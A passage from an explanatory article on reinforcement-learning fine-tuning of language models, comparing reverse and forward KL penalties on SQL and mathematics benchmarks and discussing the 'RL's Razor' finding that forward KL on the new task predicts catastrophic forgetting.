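| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL on easy prompts | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS on easy prompts | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the reverse KL penalty preserved pass@16 as well as forward KL did, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reverse KL causes the loss of variety. Forward KL did better on Spider and in mathematics, but the forward KL runs also involved splitting the prompts and rehearsing correct answers, which the reverse KL baseline did not.

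The researchers also tested α-divergences within the same method, which helps to separate these effects. These divergences are close to reverse KL at small α and close to forward KL at large α. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 increased pass@16 on Spider from 80.1% to 83.6%, so the divergence does seem to matter there. In mathematics, however, even α = 0.2 scored 57.9, far above the 48.5 of the ordinary reverse KL penalty, so most of the advantage in mathematics probably comes from the rehearsal and the split.

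### Why RL can forget less than supervised training

The drop in mathematics after SQL training is an example of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, using either GRPO with a reward for success or supervised examples for the same prompts.

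They then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and old ones. For the language models, the old tasks included general knowledge, commonsense reasoning, instruction-following and programming. As performance on the new task rose, RL left the old scores nearly unchanged, while supervised training lowered them substantially, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

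The researchers found that the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting under both methods. To study this with little compute, they trained a small network to classify images of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, which meant that many different policies could get a perfect score. They then trained the network further on only the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

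A quadratic curve in forward KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL and at most 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. Forward KL explained 71% of the variance for the language models.

The small network also allowed a test stronger than a correlation. The researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the policy closest to the original, and trained a network on them with supervision. It forgot less than one trained with RL. In a separate check, supervised training on an RL model's outputs gave the same trade-off as RL. Forgetting thus depended on which policy the model learned, and supervised training can produce a policy close to the original if it has the right examples.

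Shenfeld and colleagues also tested which feature of RL keeps the KL small. On the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from another model's wrong answers behaved like supervised training. They therefore attribute the effect to learning from the model's own samples, and reject the explanation of Lai and colleagues (2025), who attributed it to learning from wrong answers.

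The example with three answers shows why such samples help. The closest policy that is always right keeps the 3-to-1 ratio between the correct answers, and its reverse KL from the reference is log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. Supervised training on a dataset that always gives the rarer correct answer leads to a policy with a reverse KL of log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training on rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the closest policy. The plain gradient doesn't reach it exactly, because it widens the gap between the probabilities of the two correct answers. But a policy that always gives the more common correct answer is only 1.20 nats from the reference, so a policy can have a small reverse KL and still lose all variety.

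This may help explain why the old scores barely changed, while GRPO without a penalty lost 8 points in mathematics in the SQL experiment. That experiment measured success over many attempts, which falls when answers become less varied, even if a typical answer is as good as before. The models and training data also differed.

KL on the new task can't predict forgetting in every case. A model could keep the same answers on the new task and change its answers to everything else, which would give a KL of zero but severe forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why the relationship holds, or whether it extends to the largest models.

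### Does an explicit penalty help?

The RL runs in *RL's Razor* had no explicit penalty, so they show that a penalty isn't always necessary, but not whether adding one would reduce forgetting further. In the SQL experiment, the model trained with the reverse KL penalty had the lowest mathematics score in the table, 3.9 points below GRPO without a penalty. Almost two-thirds of that difference comes from three problems on the 2024 AIME and two on another small competition set, but an 8-point drop on a larger set of olympiad problems is less likely to be noise. At the least, the experiment gives no sign that the penalty preserved mathematical ability.

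One reason may be that reverse KL barely penalizes dropping an answer. Dropping one that the reference gives 10% of the time adds 0.105 nats to the KL, which lowers the objective by about 0.001 at the penalty weight of 0.01 that Li, Zhou and colleagues used. A larger weight would discourage this more, but they found that with weights above 0.02, the model learned the SQL task no better than with DAPO, which has no KL penalty.

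The KL penalty is computed only on the prompts used in training, so also training the model on old tasks addresses forgetting more directly. Ouyang and colleagues did this with pretraining text. The developer then has to decide which old abilities to keep training, and can be sure the model has kept each one only by testing it with a benchmark.
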